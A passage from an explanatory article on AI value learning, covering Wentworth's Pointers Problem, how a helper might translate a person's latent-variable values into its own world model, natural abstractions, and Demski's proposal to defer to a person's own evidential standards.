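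The commenter Sammy Martin suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. People usually care less about the future when they act than when they say what they prefer. If their values are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The comparison would help wherever acting and approving involve different biases, but it can't reveal a bias that affects both equally. It would also mislead a learner about people who approve of things only to make a good impression.

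### Values that depend on a model of the world

*The Pointers Problem*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published in 2020, raises a harder objection that applies even to a perfectly rational person.

Someone who cares about a friend wants the friend to be happy, which is different from wanting the friend to look happy. They can't observe happiness directly, so they infer it from smiles and conversations, which makes it a latent variable in their model of the world. Wentworth concludes that values are functions of latent variables in people's own models, rather than of what people observe. Values aren't simply functions of atoms either, since people cared about their friends long before anyone knew about atoms. Some of the latent variables may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

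The methods in earlier sections avoided this difficulty by using the same states for the reward function, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics. A helper could keep the person's reward function and replace $B$ with $T$. If the person instead assigns a value $u(z)$ to a latent variable $z$, a helper that describes the world in its own states $s$ needs a translation $\varphi(z|s)$, which gives the probability of each $z$ in each state:

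$$r(s) = \sum_z \varphi(z|s)\,u(z)$$

For a friend's happiness, there may be a correct translation that the helper can learn. For ghosts, there is none.

Depression is a case in between. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, rather than a single hidden condition. Suppose a woman wants her brother's depression to lift, and a treatment improves his sleep and appetite but not his mood. A helper could measure all three perfectly and still not know how far the treatment gave her what she wanted. That depends on how much each symptom counts toward what she means by depression, which is partly a belief about the illness and partly a judgement about what matters.

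A helper that uses the person's model of the world therefore inherits that model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

A learner can still partly separate beliefs from values. It can distinguish how likely someone thinks it is that their friend is happy from how much they care. But it can't say what they care about without using their concept of happiness, so the reward function has to include part of their model. Armstrong accepts this in his later research plans, which, according to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, start from simple preferences for one thing over another, each tied to the model the person was using at the time.

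Wentworth also notes that people care about strangers their choices will never affect, so their choices can't show how much they care. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a learner could infer such values from how a person's values fit together. For example, someone who helps a neighbour because they care about suffering probably cares about suffering elsewhere too.

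### How a helper might translate

Wentworth thinks that many latent variables do correspond to something real. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists several attempts to develop this idea, including work by Wentworth and David Lorell on latent variables that stay the same across different ways of describing the world. The Alignment Research Center takes a related approach in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which looks for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. The center expects the same method to work for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum physics. But *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says that the work on natural latents still has big gaps and too few concrete cases that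 connect the mathematics to real concepts.

The AI researcher Abram Demski suggests letting the person's own standards decide which model is better. Most of us would trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgment of whether someone is depressed over our own, even if the psychiatrist's theory of depression were very different from ours. A helper could likewise use any model that, by the person's own standards, tracks what they care about better. It would then have to learn what the person counts as good evidence as well as what they value. Kosoy's suggestion of giving the helper an advantage would work here too, even if the helper reasoned from the person's own initial beliefs.

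This works less well when the thing doesn't exist. Suppose someone lights incense to please the ghosts of their ancestors. As with the pill, they might also do it because their family expects it or because they like the smell. If they do it only for the ghosts, a helper might expect them to stop once they learn that there are no ghosts. Most of their other values, such as protecting their family, might not change.

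Demski imagines people whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, including their reasons for being honest and working hard. A good enough model of their brains could predict how they would react if they learned that there were no ghosts. But they might not trust that reaction, and might want to think carefully before deciding what to care about instead. A helper that treated the predicted reaction as their true values would be making that decision for them.
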